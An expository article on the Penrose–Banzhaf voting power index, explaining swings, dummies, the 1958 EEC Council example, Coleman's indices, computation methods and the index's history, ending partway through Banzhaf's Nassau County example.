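# The Banzhaf power index: its discovery by Penrose and Banzhaf, and how it measures a voter's influence

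## Voting rules, and why a voter's weight is not their power

The Banzhaf power index measures how much influence a voting rule gives each voter, based on how many combinations of the other voters' votes would let that voter decide the outcome. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, introduced it in 1965, unaware that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published the underlying idea in 1946. Researchers mostly use such measures to study bodies whose members have unequal roles. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) names the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as prominent cases.

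In many of these bodies, some members cast more votes than others. A member's share of the votes can be a badly misleading measure of their power, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Voting rules

Suppose a group has to accept or reject a proposal, and each member votes yes or no. One complete way for all the members to vote is a division. Two members can produce four divisions, three members eight, and n members 2^n. A voting rule says, for every division, whether the proposal passes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, set three conditions that any such rule must meet:

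1. If everyone votes yes, the proposal passes.
2. If everyone votes no, the proposal fails.
3. If a proposal passes in some division, it still passes when one of the no voters switches to yes.

The third condition means that extra support can never defeat a proposal. Once it holds, the first condition excludes only the rule under which nothing passes, and the second excludes only the rule under which everything passes. Simple majority, unanimity and majority with a veto for the chair meet all three conditions. The members can be people, states, parties or shareholders, provided each casts its votes as a single block. Nearly all of the theory leaves out abstention.

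Much of the literature comes from game theory. Game theorists call a voting rule a simple game, which Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described as a game where each coalition either wins outright or is completely impotent. A winning coalition is a set of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. Felsenthal and Machover dislike the word "coalition" here, with some reason, because in ordinary politics it means an alliance, whereas the members of a winning coalition need not have made any agreement.

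The most familiar way to describe a voting rule is to give each voter a weight, or number of votes, and set a quota. A proposal passes when the weights of the yes voters add up to at least the quota. The standard notation for a weighted voting rule is [q; w1, ..., wn], where q is the quota and w1, ..., wn are the weights. Simple majority among three equal members is [2; 1, 1, 1].

Some rules that don't mention weights still fit this form. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If we ignore abstentions, as Napel does in his example, we get exactly the same results by giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the other ten members a weight of 1, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members together reach 35, so they need four more votes. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen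 members can reach only 38.

### Swings and dummies

A voter has a swing when changing their vote alone would change the outcome. The voter is then decisive (some authors say "critical"). A voter who never has a swing, however the others vote, is a dummy.

A three-member example shows how little weights may have to do with swings. In [51; 50, 49, 1], which Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, calls famous, member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1. These are the eight divisions:

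| Yes voters | Total weight | Outcome | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | passes | A |
| A, B | 99 | passes | A and B |
| A, C | 51 | passes | A and C |
| B, C | 50 | fails | A |
| A | 50 | fails | B and C |
| B | 49 | fails | A |
| C | 1 | fails | A |
| nobody | 0 | fails | nobody |

Each swing takes up two rows, one where the voter votes yes and one where the voter votes no. B has one swing, when A votes yes and C votes no, and C has one, when A votes yes and B votes no. A can pass a measure with either B or C, but B and C cannot pass one without A. B's 48 extra votes therefore give it no more power than C, and exchanging their weights would not change any outcome.

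If the quota rises by one vote, to 52, A and C together fall short, so a proposal passes only when A and B both support it. C is now a dummy, and B, who was no stronger than C under the lower quota, is as strong as A. The weights have not changed. Power depends on which combinations of members reach the quota, and that is not obvious from a list of weights.

### Luxembourg in the Council of 1958

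The standard real example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The six founding states made many decisions in the Council, where each government had one representative. Article 148 of the 1957 *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority on proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive, was twelve of the seventeen votes. In the notation above, the rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

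Luxembourg seemed well represented for its population. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, points out that it had a quarter of West Germany's votes but just over 0.5% of its population. Luxembourg had one vote for its 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million.

But Luxembourg could never change the outcome under this rule. To have a swing, it would have needed the yes votes of the other five to add up to exactly 11, one short of the quota. That was impossible because their weights, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, are all even. A proposal passed if all three large states backed it, or if two of them did together with both Belgium and the Netherlands, however Luxembourg voted. The rule is therefore equivalent to [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0], which halves the quota and the other weights and gives Luxembourg no vote.

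Any odd quota up to 17 would have given Luxembourg at least one swing. Whether the drafters noticed is unclear. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, credit Steven Brams and Paul Affuso with what was probably the first academic demonstration, in 1976, by which time the Community had enlarged and changed the weights. (Leech dates it to a later paper by the same pair, from 1985.)

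Textbooks often omit that Luxembourg was a dummy only in weighted votes on Commission proposals. Article 148 contained a second version of the qualified majority, for decisions that did not require a Commission proposal, in which the twelve votes had to come from at least four members. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer, 2018) explains that this rule gave Luxembourg exactly one swing. If France, West Germany and Italy voted yes while Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, the proposal had the required twelve votes but only three supporters, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth.

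### More cases, and rules without weights

The enlarged Council of 1981 suggests that Luxembourg's case was not just a freak of small numbers. The Council had ten members and a quota of 45 out of 63. Luxembourg had weight 2 and Denmark and Ireland had 3 each, but Felsenthal and Machover observe that all three had the same voting power. The other seven members had weights of 10 or 5, so their yes votes always added up to a multiple of five. The three small states together had 8 votes, which could make up a shortfall of five but never one of ten. Any two of them could make up five votes (2 + 3 or 3 + 3) and none could do so alone, so the extra vote that Denmark and Ireland each had made no difference to any outcome.

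Leech found similar cases inside the IMF, whose member countries mostly form groups that share one seat on the Executive Board. In 2003 one group consisted of Spain, Mexico, Venezuela and five Central American countries. If the group decided by simple majority of its weighted votes, the threshold was 46,495. Any two of the three large members could pass it together. Spain, the largest, had 30,739 votes, and the five Central American countries together had only about 9,300, too few to bring Spain to the threshold. All five were therefore dummies, and the three large members had equal power despite their unequal weights. In the Nordic and Baltic group, Leech searched all the possible outcomes by computer and found one dummy, Estonia, with 902 of the 76,276 votes.

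These are extreme cases. More often, every member has some swings, but power is not proportional to weight. A more basic problem is that different sets of weights can describe the same voting rule, so weights cannot measure power. In Napel's example, the three members of a council hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and no one can do it alone, so [2; 1, 1, 1] describes the same rule. Someone who judged power by the first set of weights would rank the members far apart, while someone who used the second would call them equal.

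Other rules cannot be expressed with weights at all. Napel gives an example with six members, A to F, equivalent to a rule in which the members form three pairs, AB, CD and EF, and a proposal passes when both members of at least one pair vote yes. If some set of weights with quota q reproduced this rule, the winning coalitions AB and CDEF would each weigh at least q, so the six members together would weigh at least 2q. But ACE and BDF both lose, since neither contains a complete pair, so each would weigh less than q, and the six members together would weigh less than 2q. These totals contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

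This example is artificial, but the Council of the European Union currently uses a rule of the same kind. As Kovács and colleagues explain, a proposal normally needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the Union's population. Each requirement is a weighted rule on its own, but the two together cannot be expressed as a single weighted rule. A measure of power still has to work for such combinations.

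### Power from the rule alone

Everything so far concerns a priori voting power, the power a voter has from the voting rule alone. Actual power also depends on opinions, alliances and skill, and can differ a great deal from a priori power.

In 1995 France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each in the Council, but not necessarily the same influence over European decisions. Felsenthal and Machover note that influence also depends on such things as diplomatic skill, political clout, how far apart governments are on an issue and how strongly each feels about it. The four countries' equal weights made them equal only under the voting rule. Felsenthal and Machover compare this formal equality to equality before the law. Two people may have the same right to bring a case to court even if one can afford a much better lawyer. That equal right is still a fact about the legal system,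 and it matters to anyone drafting or judging that system.

Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, made the same distinction for American elections. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little hope of affecting the result because most of the neighbours choose to vote Democratic. Banzhaf wanted to measure only the inequalities "inherent in the rules", because only those can fairly be blamed on the rules.

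Luxembourg shows that a state's actual influence can differ from its a priori voting power. Mayer argues that it was far from powerless in the early Community. It had close economic ties with Belgium and the Netherlands, and if the three decided their position by majority and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have been as powerful as either partner. Its prime minister, Pierre Werner, also mediated when France boycotted the Council in 1965. Neither point contradicts the arithmetic of the 1958 rule. The bloc depends on an agreement that Article 148 did not contain, and Mayer supports that assumption with historical reasons rather than a record of votes. Werner's mediation was actual influence, which an a priori analysis deliberately excludes.

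The analysis is mainly meant for designing and comparing rules, though some political scientists think it sets too much aside to be useful for studying real councils. Leech asks what would happen if the Union based its weights on actual behaviour. France might get fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, and Britain, then still a member, more because it tends to go its own way. That would look arbitrary and give no guidance on how many votes a new member should have. Rules also outlast the governments that vote under them, and changing them can have unplanned effects. Shapley and Shubik (1954) warned in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* that the mathematics of a voting system may hide a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended.

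Arithmetic is enough to identify a dummy or two voters with interchangeable positions, but saying how much more power France had than Belgium under the 1958 rule requires a way to measure power. The two most widely used methods are the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, whose rescaled form is the Banzhaf index, and the Shapley–Shubik index. The first is based on the ways members can vote, and the second on the orders in which voters might join a coalition. Both give Luxembourg zero in 1958 and give equal values to the members with 49 votes and 1 vote in the three-member example, but they differ on how far France was ahead of Belgium.

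## Counting swings: the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Banzhaf index

To measure a voter's power by counting, leave that voter's own vote open and look at how everyone else can vote. In a body of n members, the other n − 1 can vote in 2^(n−1) ways. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, ψ (the Greek letter psi), is the proportion of these in which the voter has a swing:

ψ = (the voter's swings) ÷ 2^(n−1)

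A dummy has a ψ of 0. A dictator, whose vote alone settles every question, has a ψ of 1. The Banzhaf index, β (beta), is the voter's share of all the swings in the body:

β = (the voter's swings) ÷ (the swings of all the voters added together)

Dividing a voter's ψ by the sum of everyone's ψ also gives β, because the factor 2^(n−1) cancels. The values of β therefore always add up to 1, but the values of ψ usually don't.

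Napel gives the definition of ψ in the notation of game theory. Let v(S) be 1 if a set S of voters wins and 0 if it loses. For voter i,

ψ_i = (1 ÷ 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket is 1 when adding i turns a losing set into a winning one and 0 otherwise. It can never be −1, because extra support cannot defeat a proposal. Under a weighted voting rule with whole-number weights, voter i has a swing exactly when the others who vote yes weigh at least q − w_i and at most q − 1: enough for i to complete the quota, but not enough to reach it without i.

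### Two worked examples

The rule [3; 2, 1, 1], for members A, B and C, has the same winning coalitions as the earlier example [51; 50, 49, 1]. For each member, the other two can vote in four ways.

| Member | Weight needed from the others | Others who vote yes | Swings | ψ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 | B; C; B and C | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| B | 2 | A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| C | 2 | A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

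A has three times the power of B or C with twice the weight.

In the Council of 1958, [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], each member faces five others, who can vote in 32 ways. France, with four votes, has a swing when the others supply between 8 and 11. If West Germany and Italy both vote yes, they supply 8, and France has a swing unless Belgium and the Netherlands both vote yes too. That leaves three ways for Belgium and the Netherlands to vote, and Luxembourg can vote either way, so there are six swings. If only one of the two large states votes yes, Belgium and the Netherlands must both vote yes to reach 8. Either large state can be the one voting yes, and Luxembourg can again vote either way, which adds four swings. If neither large state votes yes, the other three have too few votes. France therefore has ten swings.

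Belgium has a swing when the other states cast 10 or 11 yes votes. This happens only when exactly two large states and the Netherlands vote yes. There are three possible pairs of large states, and Luxembourg can vote either way, so Belgium has six swings, while Luxembourg has none.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Swings, out of 32 | ψ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 5/16 | 5/21 (23.8%) |
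| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 3/16 | 1/7 (14.3%) |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this measure France was one and two-thirds times as powerful as Belgium, although it had twice as many votes. The two middle-sized states gained most from Luxembourg's lack of swings. Their share of the swings was well above their share of the votes, while the large states' shares of swings and votes were almost equal.

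Such counts can be checked, because a voter's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that contain the voter minus the number that don't. Adding France to a winning coalition without it produces another winning coalition, so each winning coalition without France can be paired with one that contains it. The remaining winning coalitions all contain France and would lose if it dropped out, so each is a swing. The 1958 rule has 14 winning coalitions, 12 with France and 2 without, which again gives 10 swings.

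In a legislature, a party's share of power can also differ from its share of seats. The blog post *Voting power (2)* calculates the Banzhaf index for the Australian Senate of 2020, treating each party as a bloc. The government held 36 of the 76 seats, three short of a majority, and had 53% of the swings. The opposition, with 26 seats, and the Greens, with 9, had about 12% each.

Terminology varies between authors. ψ is also called the "absolute Banzhaf index" or "Banzhaf value", and *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) uses "probabilistic Penrose–Banzhaf power index". Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, use β for what Felsenthal and Machover call ψ. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, divide the swings by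 2^n, so their values are half as large as those above. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking which divisor each paper uses.

### Power and success

Penrose started from a different question: how often does a voter end up on the side that prevails? A voter prevails by voting yes on a proposal that passes or no on one that fails. Let r be the proportion of all 2^n divisions in which this happens. Penrose's identity links it to the count of swings:

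ψ = 2r − 1

The proof needs only to pair each division with the one that differs from it in this voter's vote alone. This gives 2^(n−1) pairs, of two kinds.

- In some pairs the voter is decisive. The proposal then passes with the voter's yes and fails with the voter's no, since the reverse would mean that extra support had defeated it. The voter prevails in both divisions.
- In the other pairs the outcome is the same both times. The voter votes yes once and no once, and so prevails in exactly one of the two divisions.

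If the voter has s swings, they prevail in 2s + (2^(n−1) − s) = 2^(n−1) + s divisions. Dividing by 2^n gives r = 1/2 + ψ/2, which rearranges to the identity.

The 1958 figures agree, with France prevailing in 32 + 10 = 42 of the 64 divisions, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg was on the prevailing side half the time without ever affecting a result. Felsenthal and Machover regard r as a poor measure of power because it mixes influence with luck, a distinction they take from the political theorist Brian Barry. A dummy always has an r of one half, so subtracting one half from r and doubling the result gives a scale on which a dummy has 0 and a dictator 1.

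As a count of divisions, the identity is arithmetic and holds for every voting rule. It also holds for probabilities if all divisions are equally likely, that is, if each member votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. ψ is then the probability that the voter is decisive, and r is the probability that the voter prevails. Without that assumption, the identity can fail. If three members decide by simple majority and always agree, each of them always prevails but none is ever decisive, because the other two votes are enough. Napel notes more generally that the relation excludes common biases and dependencies among the voters.

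### What a vote is worth

ψ also has an interpretation in money, which Felsenthal and Machover credit to the political philosopher Peter Morriss. A council is about to vote on a proposal. You gain £1 million if it passes and lose £1 million if it fails. You know the voting rule but nothing at all about the members' views. One of them offers to sell you their vote. The most you should pay, if you care only about your average gain, is ψ times £1 million.

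To see why, let A be the proportion of divisions in which the proposal passes. Without the vote, your expected result in millions is A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1. If you buy the vote, you will cast it for the proposal. The proposal's chance of passing is exactly ψ higher when the member votes yes than when the member votes no, because the vote changes the outcome only when the member is decisive. Before the purchase, the member was equally likely to vote yes or no, so A lies halfway between these two chances. Fixing the vote at yes therefore raises the chance of passage from A to A + ψ/2. The difference between winning £1 million and losing £1 million is £2 million, so your expected gain is 2 × ψ/2, or ψ million pounds.

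In the Council of 1958, a proposal passed in 14 of 64 divisions, so your expected loss would be £562,500. If you controlled France's vote, the proposal would pass in 12 of the 32 ways the others can vote, and your expected loss would shrink to £250,000. France's vote is worth the difference, £312,500, which is 5/16 of a million. By the same reasoning, Belgium's is worth £187,500 and Luxembourg's is worth nothing.

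Each of these prices is for a single vote. Adding them does not give the price of several votes together, because a buyer would cast those votes as a bloc and the members would no longer vote independently.

### What rescaling loses

Within a single voting rule, ψ and β give the same ratios between voters' power. France had 5/3 of Belgium's power whichever is used. Comparing β across two rules, however, can be misleading.

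In an example from Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), the first three members must all agree under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], and the fourth is a dummy. Giving the fourth member one vote without changing the quota produces [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], under which any three of the four can pass a proposal.

| For the first voter | [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] | [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Swings, out of 8 | 2 | 3 |
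| ψ | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Sum of ψ over all four voters | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| β | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The first voter used to be decisive only when the second and third both voted yes. Under the new rule, the first voter is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which raises their power over outcomes by half. But their β has fallen, because the total number of swings has doubled. Someone who looked only at β would conclude that the change hurt the first voter.

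The European Community's 1986 enlargement produced the opposite error. When Spain and Portugal joined, all ten existing members lost some voting power in the Council. Ireland's ψ fell only slightly, from 26/512 (about 5.1%) to 102/2,048 (about 5.0%). But its β rose from about 4.1% to 4.6%, because the other old members had lost more. As Felsenthal and Machover point out, this increase does not mean that Ireland had more say than before.

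The mistake used to be common, and Felsenthal and Machover admit that they had treated β this way themselves. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley had already warned in 1979, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, that rescaling was "not as innocent as it seems", but most users of the index took no notice. Dubey and Shapley preferred ψ, which they called "swing probabilities".

Rescaling also removes the link with probability. A ψ of 5/16 is the chance that France will be decisive if all divisions are equally likely, but a β of 5/21 is only France's share of the 42 swings. That total has no simple meaning, because several members can be decisive in the same division. Napel advises applying the rescaled index "with care". It is convenient for describing members' relative positions under one rule, but ψ is the figure to use for judging a change of rule.

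### Preventing action and initiating it

Even ψ combines a voter's ability to stop a proposal that would otherwise pass with the ability to secure one that would otherwise fail, and members of a real council may value these quite differently. The American sociologist James Coleman separated the two in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), where he also measured how easily the body as a whole can reach a decision.

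The power of the body to act, A, is the proportion of all 2^n divisions in which a proposal passes. A member's power to prevent action is the proportion of winning coalitions that would lose if the member withdrew. A member's power to initiate action is the proportion of losing sets that would win if the member joined. Both have the member's swings on top and differ only in the denominator:

power to prevent action = swings ÷ winning coalitions

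power to initiate action = swings ÷ losing sets

In the Council of 1958, 14 sets of members were winning and 50 were losing. France's power to prevent action was therefore 10/14, or 71%, and its power to initiate action was 10/50, or 20%. For Belgium the figures were 6/14 (43%) and 6/50 (12%). Every member with any power had much more power to prevent action than to initiate it, as one would expect with a quota of twelve votes out of seventeen.

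Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains that a member's power to prevent action can differ greatly from their power to initiate it. A member with a veto always scores 1 for power to prevent action, but may have very little power to initiate it. The United States is in this position in the IMF, where it can veto certain major decisions. A fire alarm that any one person can set off is the opposite case, since each person has complete power to initiate action and almost none to prevent it. The figures for a body of six members are as follows:

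| Rule and member | Body's power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, any member | 1/64 | 1 | 1/63 | 1/32 |
| Fire alarm, any member | 63/64 | 1/63 | 1 | 1/32 |
| Council of 1958, France | 14/64 | 10/14 | 10/50 | 10/32 |

Unanimity and the fire alarm give every member the same ψ, because under either rule a member is decisive in just one of the 32 ways the others can vote. Under unanimity that happens when all the others vote yes, and with the alarm when they all vote no. So someone who knows only the values of ψ cannot tell whether the body acts almost always or almost never.

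The measure ψ equals 2A times the power to prevent action, and also 2(1 − A) times the power to initiate it. For France, 2 × 14/64 × 10/14 and 2 × 50/64 × 10/50 both equal 10/32. ψ is also the harmonic mean of the two powers. France's powers have reciprocals 14/10 and 50/10, which average 32/10, and the reciprocal of that average is 10/32. When exactly half of all divisions pass, as with simple majority among an odd number of equal members, the two powers and ψ are equal.

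Rescaling either of Coleman's powers so that the members' values add up to 1 gives β, because the denominators cancel. Leech, like Felsenthal and Machover, thinks this is why many writers took Coleman's work for a restatement of Banzhaf's. But the rescaling removes the information that Coleman added. In the table, β is 1/6 for each member under both unanimity and the fire alarm, and it would be 1/6 under simple majority too.

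That information matters for bodies with high quotas. Coleman found that the UN Security Council was nearly immobilised from the start, and that enlarging it further reduced its power to act. The arithmetic supports this if abstentions are ignored. The original Council had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so it would pass in 57 of 2,048 possible divisions, or 2.8%. With fifteen members and nine votes required, a resolution passes in 848 of 32,768, or 2.6%. A permanent member can always prevent action, but its power to initiate action is under 3%.

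### Computing the measure for large bodies

Pencil and paper are enough for a few members, and a computer can extend the same method by going through every division in turn. Napel describes a way to program this for n members by writing the numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1 in binary and letting each digit stand for one member's vote. With five members, 21 is 10101 in binary, so it represents the division in which the first, third and fifth vote yes. This method works for any voting rule, including those without weights. In the present Council of the European Union, which has 27 members, it means checking about 67 million combinations of the other members' votes for each state. A computer can manage this easily, but every additional member doubles the number of combinations. The US Electoral College has 51 voters if each state and the District of Columbia votes as a bloc, and for each voter there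 are more than a thousand trillion combinations of the other 50 votes.

Weighted voting rules permit a much faster method. Whether a voter has a swing depends only on the total weight of the others who vote yes, so it is enough to count how many sets of the other voters have each possible total weight. Multiplying out a polynomial called a generating function gives these counts as its coefficients. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used this method for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1962, and Steven Brams and Paul Affuso applied it to the Banzhaf index in 1976.

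Give each of the other voters a factor 1 + x^w, where w is that voter's weight. Choosing the 1 corresponds to a no vote, and choosing x^w to a yes vote. Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so each yes vote adds its weight to the exponent. For France in 1958, the others have weights 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the product is

(1 + x^4)^2 (1 + x^2)^2 (1 + x)

= 1 + x + 2x^2 + 2x^3 + 3x^4 + 3x^5 + 4x^6 + 4x^7 + 3x^8 + 3x^9 + 2x^10 + 2x^11 + x^12 + x^13.

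The term 3x^8 means that three sets of the other members each have a total weight of 8. France has a swing when the others supply 8, 9, 10 or 11 votes, so adding those four coefficients gives it 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 swings. Luxembourg has a swing only when the others supply exactly 11 votes. Its polynomial, (1 + x^4)^3 (1 + x^2)^2, contains only even powers of x, so the coefficient of x^11 is zero and Luxembourg has no swings.

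For the Electoral College, a program needs to track at most 539 possible totals, from 0 to 538, instead of a thousand trillion combinations. Matsui and Matsui report that a program using dynamic programming, a closely related method, handled all 51 voters in a few minutes on an ordinary workstation of the late 1990s. With the electoral votes of that period, the largest state, with 54 votes, had a ψ of 0.466, and the eight smallest members, with 3 votes each, had a ψ of 0.023. The largest state had about 20 times the power of each of the smallest members, with 18 times the weight.

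### How hard the general problem is

The polynomial method is fast only when the weights are moderate. If the weights are very large and few combinations of voters share the same total, the polynomial can have almost as many terms as there are combinations, so the method is no faster than checking every combination. Theoretical results suggest that no method is fast for all weights.

Matsui and Matsui show that even telling whether a voter is a dummy is hard, because a fast test for dummies would also solve the partition problem. That problem asks whether a list of whole numbers with an even total can be split into two groups with equal sums. It is a standard example of an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Suppose the numbers are voting weights, an extra voter has a single vote, and the quota is just above half the total. The extra voter has a swing only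 if some set of the others holds exactly half of their combined weight, meaning that the numbers can be split equally.

Counting the swings is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. It is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) studied how hard it is to decide which of two weighted rules would give a voter, such as a government, more power. The comparison does not require the exact values, but they proved that it is still hard: it is complete for PP, a class that includes every problem in NP.

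These results concern the worst case and have little bearing on the bodies that researchers usually study. The Electoral College and the old Council of Ministers had quotas in the tens or hundreds. Even where the weights run into the thousands, as in the IMF, exact computation may be feasible, because the computing time depends on the size of the quota and need not double with each new member.

Kakimura and Terai improved on the earlier exact methods in November 2025. Those methods needed time proportional to nq, the number of voters times the quota, to find the index for every voter. The new algorithm needs time proportional to n + q log q. For 200 voters and a quota of one million, nq is 200 million, while q log q is about 20 million with logarithms to base 2. (Constant factors, which such formulas leave out, would affect the real running times.)

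The simplest form of the polynomial method multiplies out a separate product for each voter. Kakimura and Terai save work by multiplying all the voters' factors together once, using the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for multiplying long polynomials quickly. They then get each voter's polynomial by dividing out that voter's factor, 1 + x^w. Dividing by 1 + x^w is the same as multiplying by the infinite series 1 − x^w + x^(2w) − x^(3w) + …, which is why the title of their paper refers to power series. Only the terms below the quota q matter, and there are about q/w of them.

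For example, under the 1958 rule, the coefficients of x^8, x^4 and x^0 in the product for all six members are 6, 4 and 1. Dividing out France's factor, 1 + x^4, gives a coefficient of 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 for x^8, the same as before. The algorithm also computes running totals of the coefficients in advance, so it can find the sum over a range such as 8 to 11 with one subtraction. Voters with equal weights have equal power, so it needs only one calculation for each different weight.

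When exact methods take too long, researchers can estimate ψ by sampling. In each trial, they toss a coin to set each of the other voters' votes, then check whether the voter in question is decisive. The proportion of trials with a swing is an unbiased estimate of ψ. With 10,000 trials and a true value of 5/16, the estimate will be within about 0.009 of the truth 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (2018) gives a formula for the number of trials needed, which grows with the inverse square of the permitted error but only slowly with the required confidence.

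Sampling is least useful for the weakest voters. A member who is decisive once in a million divisions will most likely show no swings in 10,000 trials, and so will look like a dummy. Sampling cannot prove that a voter is a dummy, however many trials one runs.

For companies with a few large shareholders and thousands of small ones, *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* combines an exact method with an approximation by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The combined method goes through every combination of votes among the large shareholders and treats the total vote of the small ones as roughly normally distributed. This keeps the number of combinations manageable and avoids approximating the votes of the large shareholders, where approximation would cause the largest errors.

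## Penrose, Banzhaf and the other discoverers

People complained that votes and power differ before anyone had a good way to measure the difference. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members always voted together. In a pamphlet published the next year, he explained why a bloc's power need not match its size and made a rough attempt to measure that power. Felsenthal and Machover think his method amounted to counting the winning coalitions that included a state and would lose if any one member left.

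Martin was right about the principle but had no grounds for complaint about the House. If each of the thirteen states had cast its share of the 65 seats as a bloc, the voting rule would have been [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1]. Felsenthal and Machover found that each state's power under that rule would have been almost exactly proportional to its seats. In practice, party, region and economic interest divided the House more than state loyalty did. The pamphlet had no influence on later work, and the political scientist William Riker did not write about it until 1986.

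### Penrose and the United Nations

Lionel Penrose (1898–1972) studied mathematics at Cambridge, then trained as a doctor, and did most of his research in genetics and psychiatry. He and his son, the mathematician Roger Penrose, also devised the Penrose triangle and the Penrose stairs, impossible objects that M. C. Escher made popular.

Penrose's interest in voting came from the new United Nations, which many people hoped would grow into a world government. He wanted to know how many votes nations of very different sizes should have in a world assembly. His answer, now called the square-root rule, depends on how much power a single vote has, so he first had to define power in his 1946 paper, *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*.

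Penrose measured a voter's power by how much the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, or r − 1/2 in the notation above. He then stated without proof that this equals half the probability that the voter is decisive, which is Penrose's identity. He seems to have thought it needed no proof. He assumed that the other voters were "indifferent" and voted at random, which amounts to treating all divisions as equally likely. He discussed only majority votes, but he let some voters act together as a bloc, so in effect he covered weighted voting with a quota of about half.

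In his 73-page book *On the Objective Study of Crowd Behaviour* (1952), Penrose doubled his earlier measure of power to 2r − 1, which equals ψ. France in the Council of 1958 would have had a power of 5/32 by the first measure and 5/16 by the second. He did not explain the change, and he mentioned his earlier paper only in the bibliography.

The book also stated that the ratio between two voters' power approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows, provided no weight is large compared with the total. Penrose's proof was faulty because his conditions were not strict enough, but the result holds in a wide range of cases. Mathematicians were still working out which ones half a century later.

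Almost nobody took up Penrose's work on voting power. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the Cold War ended hopes of a world government, and with them interest in how one might vote. They offer this only as a partial explanation, and it doesn't explain why people who later studied American legislatures and counties didn't come across Penrose. They may also have missed his work because he wrote for statisticians and readers interested in crowds, while they were mostly game theorists, lawyers and political scientists.

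Penrose remained interested in the subject. A folder of his papers from 1944 to 1966, which the Wellcome Collection lists as *Statistics of Elections*, contains two pages of notes by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane on the 1946 paper and a typescript called "Equitable voting in the United Nations". Penrose also spoke to the Statistical Society in February 1954, according to the Wellcome Collection's *TS of a Talk on Election Statistics*.

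Later in 1954 the American game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their own index, and most readers credited them with inventing the subject. They also claimed that any other way of measuring power in a committee would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover explain that this was false, but readers who were not mathematicians had little reason to doubt Shapley and Shubik's claim.

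### Banzhaf and the New York counties

John Banzhaf came to the problem through the law. He trained as an electrical engineer before going to law school, and later became a law professor who, as JD Supra notes, attracted controversy for his campaigns against smoking and obesity.

In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court allowed federal courts to hear complaints about unequal electoral districts. In 1964, *Wesberry v. Sanders* required congressional districts to have roughly equal populations, and *Reynolds v. Sims* required the same of state legislative districts. Courts soon began to apply "one person, one vote" to local government as well. This was a problem for many counties in New York, where each town sent one supervisor to the county board, whatever the town's size. Weighted voting looked like an easy solution, because a county could keep its towns and supervisors and give each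 supervisor votes in proportion to the town's population.

Banzhaf attacked this solution in his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. His best-known example is Nassau County, on Long Island, which already had weighted voting. Its Board of Supervisors had two members from Hempstead, by far the largest municipality, and one from each of the other four.

| Supervisor | Votes in 1958 | Votes in 1964 |
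|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 9 each | 31 each |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 21 |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 28 |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 2 |
| Long Beach | 1 | 2 |
| Votes needed | 16 of 30 | 58 of 115 |

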